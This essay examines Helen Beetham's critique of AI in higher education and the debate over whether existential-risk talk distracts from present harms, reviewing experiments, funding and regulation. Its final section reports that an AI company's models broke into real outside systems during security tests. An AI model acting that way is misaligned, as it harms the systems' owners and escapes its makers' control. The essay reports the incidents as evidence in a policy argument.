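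Most of the post is about the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, which has much more to do with growth than with risk. In it, ministers promised planning reforms to make data centres easier to build. Beetham doubts that the public will get much in return. One £2 billion site in Oxfordshire is supposed to create 100 permanent jobs, and she calculates that a £24 million skills programme for schools amounts to £8 per student a year. She would prefer publicly controlled computing infrastructure, with a say for the people whom commercial AI serves worst, and civil servants with enough expertise to advise ministers independently of the companies.

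She identifies the plan's author, Matt Clifford, as a major AI investor, but leaves out that he had also been Sunak's representative for the summit. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned him in that role a week after the summit ended (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). His summit role would have supported her argument better than the hackathon, because it puts an investor at the centre of both the safety and growth agendas, though it still wouldn't show that he was insincere about the risks.

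Beetham also complained that foreign companies kept buying up Britain's AI firms, and she described Faculty as the one homegrown company the government was keen to support. In January 2026, the Dublin-based consultancy Accenture announced that it had agreed to buy Faculty.

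## Does talk of future risk draw attention from present harms, as Beetham, Bender and Gebru hold?

Most of the harms Beetham writes about are ones people are already suffering. Like Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, she claims that warnings of a future catastrophe make such harms harder to deal with, because the public and governments have limited attention. Researchers have tested this on members of the public and found little sign of it. They know much less about how such warnings affect funding and legislation, where the claim is more plausible.

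### The harms Beetham puts first

Beetham writes at length about the people who prepare and correct training data, whose pay she puts at $1 to $3 an hour. On Pondering AI, she credited *Time* with exposing how AI companies exploit workers in poorer countries. *Time* had reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Beetham added that much data work is highly skilled and continues after a model is released. When a chatbot produces a thought-provoking lesson plan, she said, it is drawing on teachers' labour.

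Beetham objects to image generators that reproduce stereotypes, but as a former teacher of creative writing she has more to say about prose. Language models tend to produce a standard kind of writing that she considers middle-class, anglophone, white and typically male. At university, somebody praised her for writing like a man. She also worries about the energy and water that AI uses.

In her 2025 post, Beetham links predictive AI to violence by Israel, China, Saudi Arabia and the US military, and to deportations from the United States. She argues that generative AI makes this worse, because once people know that any picture could be fake, they can dismiss real evidence of the violence.

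The harm closest to Beetham's work is what she calls the expertise paradox. Experts can use a chatbot well because they notice its mistakes and know which shortcuts are safe. Students can't yet do either, and a shortcut may let them skip the difficulty they needed to face. The same thing happens at work when a firm gives a chatbot the routine tasks that once trained its junior staff.

Some of Beetham's evidence on this subject is weak or out of date. She cites a December 2024 test in which the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions correctly. This was apparently SimpleQA, which OpenAI built from questions its earlier models tended to get wrong, so the score is a poor guide to ordinary use. She also cites evidence that AI slows down professional programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) later followed 802 developers at a firm that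 had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share later reverted did not rise. This should not reassure Beetham, since a tool that speeds up experts may threaten junior jobs even more.

### What universities owe, and what they could build

Beetham describes her ethics as relational. This means asking what people and institutions owe each other, and which of them has the power to act on it, instead of judging one lecturer's use of a chatbot. A lecturer can't inspect the training data or raise a Kenyan worker's pay, but a university can refuse to sign the contract, and a university sector might get the terms changed.

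Beetham applies the same thinking to students. In her follow-up to the ALT talk, she opposed banning the private use of chatbots and relying on detection software, because with detection software teachers would be lying about how well it works and inviting students to lie in return. She thought a course could reasonably require AI if the task was to find out what the tools do, but that in most situations students should have an alternative. She calls these alternatives "spaces of principled refusal".

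Her main remedy is for universities to build open models together. She acknowledges that companies have hired away many academic AI researchers, that rich universities may build for themselves and leave the rest behind, and that the biggest firms could take over whatever succeeds. She also admits that she doesn't fully understand the technical challenges. If universities can't avoid commercial models, she would at least like them to negotiate as a group, as they already do over subscriptions.

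This is a sensible remedy for some of the harms on her list. A consortium could pay its data workers properly and choose its texts with care. But it would still need electricity, and it wouldn't affect what armies and police forces buy.

Beetham also hoped that the EU's duties for high-risk systems would oblige suppliers to show that their products were fit for education. The EU has since postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as deciding admissions and marking exams. Until then, universities that want such assurances will have to get them by contract.

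### What Bender and Gebru argue

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Bender described the paper in UW News, the University of Washington's news service, as the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of the technology's rapid growth. The paper is not about extinction. It points out that training uses a great deal of energy, and that the people climate change hurts first are often those least likely to benefit from an English-language model. It also argues that a huge collection of web text isn't a fair sample of humanity, because some groups post far more than others, and that nobody can properly document a collection of that size.

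Readers assume that somebody means what a fluent text says, so a program that means nothing can still spread abuse and falsehoods. The paper also warns that the race for bigger models diverts researchers from other approaches to language. This warning resembles the later claim that talk of future risk distracts from present harms, but here the models themselves are the distraction.

According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru after she refused to take her name off the paper, nine days before the conference accepted it. Google maintains that she resigned. Beetham wrote that companies had dismissed the people who raised ethical risks, and Gebru's is the best-known case. It is good evidence that a company may not tolerate criticism of its products from its own staff, but not that talk of future risk draws attention from present harms, because it happened in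 December 2020, more than two years before the open letters about extinction.

In their 2023 reply to the pause letter, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that talk of future risk distracts from present harms. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and blamed these on people and companies rather than on imaginary "digital minds". They agreed with the letter on some points, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Gebru went further in June 2023 and called the warnings a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI.

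In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the name TESCREAL to the people they blamed. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to eugenics and argue that they have made general AI look like a route to utopia. According to Globaia's summary, they also argue that nobody can use the usual engineering methods to test the safety of a system meant to do any task under any circumstances. This last argument is good, and many AI safety researchers would accept it.

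The acronym is less useful. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines the seven parts separately, and somebody could easily hold one without the others. An effective altruist, for instance, need not want to settle space and create posthuman minds, as extropians do. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, also points out that Gebru and Torres shortened a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton. They kept his claim that replacement by digital minds is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but left out his next words, that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The omission matters because Hinton was saying that one can worry about both replacement and present harms.

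Bender's later book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con* (2025), treats people who predict doom from AI and people who predict abundance as selling the same product. Some readers take the book as support for rejecting AI altogether. Cepek, for example, cites it in an article that calls for "complete resistance" in first-year writing courses.

### Where Beetham agrees with them and where she doesn't

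Beetham shares many terms with Bender and Gebru, including "synthetic media", and has a similar view of language. In her early post *On language, language models and writing*, she says that language models handle genres as patterns in data. Downes quotes her as writing that models do not produce an "accountable relationship between words and world, self and others". Bender would probably agree about words and the world. The part about self and others owes more to Beetham's years with people who teach writing, who see a student essay as partly an attempt to find a voice.

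Beetham is also less inclined than Bender to treat the output as empty. In 2025 she wrote that data models are "not unreasonable" but a new way of organising the reasoning of labellers, engineers and users who never meet and can't question one another. Bender's parrot is a poor image for this, because Beetham's complaint is that the machine hides the many people who did mean something.

Beetham's references also vary with the subject. The follow-up to the ALT talk doesn't mention Bender or Gebru. It relies on Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who became president of the messaging service Signal, for the claim that universities lack the resources to build their own AI infrastructure. Whittaker has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story", but Beetham cites her only on universities.

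Beetham doesn't quite claim in these texts that talk of future risk distracts from present harms. She comes closest in 2025, when she complains that the pursuit of general AI is the excuse for today's systems. But her complaint is about the promise of powerful AI. Warnings about it could have the opposite effect, because people who fear a technology usually become less patient with its faults.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

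BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) puts the psychological version of the claim as a question: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people think this way. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

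Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

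The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased people's sense that AI could cause such harms. The strongest evidence for the distraction claim came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

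In that third experiment, every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the two would matter about equally if they happened. Anyone who had pictured human extinction would probably have said it mattered more, so the headlines may not have produced the fear critics have in mind. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of months of news coverage. And participants could rate themselves very worried about every harm at once, whereas a minister has to divide a limited budget among them.

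Häggström mentions an earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023) that supports the same conclusion. People who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on AI ethics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to act on AI risk, conclude in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. If the warnings don't hold people's attention for long, they probably don't take much of it away from anything else.

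### Money and legislative time

The critics are concerned with more than individual worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction among individuals, but notes that it does not settle whether talk of future risk diverts funding, expertise and regulation from present harms.

Grunewald (2023), on whom both Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues rely, tried to answer that question with five kinds of evidence from the year of the open letters, starting with policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, although the British summit gave more weight to catastrophic risks. Grunewald also found that Google searches for critics such as Bender and for groups such as the AI Now Institute mostly held steady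 or rose, and that several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before.

Funding for the critics continued too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's research institute. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald's fifth point was a comparison with environmentalism, where worry about climate change doesn't seem to have stopped rich countries from cleaning their air.

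None of this is strong evidence, as Grunewald admits. ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI, so the critics might have gained even more without the talk of extinction. Foundations plan their grants months ahead, and the data ended after less than a year. President Trump also revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Swoboda and colleagues set the claim out as a formal argument with two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk brings in investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, and turns public debate and legislation towards the future. The second is that these effects draw attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either step. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives already had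 influence, and politicians kept passing laws on deepfakes.

They go too far in saying there is no evidence that such talk attracts investment, since Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded. Their rebuttal also relies on Grunewald, so it adds less evidence than it seems to. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They do concede that there may be some trade-offs, for example because cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

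AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a better case for the critics by looking at funding. It points to $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, has directed to AI safety research. By comparison, ten foundations together promised $200 million for present harms. But this doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. Open Philanthropy also funds global health and work on pandemics, and if it had ignored AI safety, it would probably have spent that money on those rather than on algorithmic bias.

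Government time is harder to expand than philanthropy, and the critics have some support here. The British institute that tests frontier models set bias aside in 2025. In the EU, duties on the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while those on systems that mark exams have been delayed until December 2027. Fear of extinction doesn't seem to have caused that delay, though. The European Commission blamed late technical standards and wanted to lighten the burden on business, the kind of motive Beetham would expect.

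Häggström explains why talk of future risk could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. If AI ethics and AI safety share a fixed budget, a gain for one is a loss for the other. But if interest in safety makes people take the whole subject of AI's effects more seriously, ethics may gain as well. He also notes that the demands to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He thinks the most important question is whether the risk is real, since a real risk of extinction would deserve attention even if other causes received less. This seems right, and it makes the distraction claim less important than both camps tend to assume. He is less persuasive when he speculates that his opponents' politics stop them from accepting a danger that would kill everyone equally, because this is an argument about motives, much like the ones he objects to.

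### Whether the harms are really separate

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests some of those connections, arguing that the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse even if nobody builds a superhuman machine. One can imagine that a country whose people no longer trust the news would handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. The paper offers possible mechanisms without estimating how likely they are.

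Beetham makes a similar argument about austerity and the decline of democracy. In her 2025 post, she argues that universities can't set AI aside to deal with these problems, because the problems are, in a phrase she quotes, "interconnected and co-constituted" with AI. If that is a good reply to people who think AI distracts from austerity, it also works fairly well against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from surveillance.

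Present harms and future risks have also become harder to separate. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Such a break-in is a present harm, with a victim and a company that ought to answer for it, so it belongs to AI ethics as Bender and Gebru define it. It is also a small-scale example of what AI safety researchers had warned about, a capable system doing something its makers didn't want. These incidents are far less serious than human extinction, and a sceptic can fairly blame them on carelessness. But a regulator trying to prevent another would need to examine both the company's conduct and the model's behaviour.
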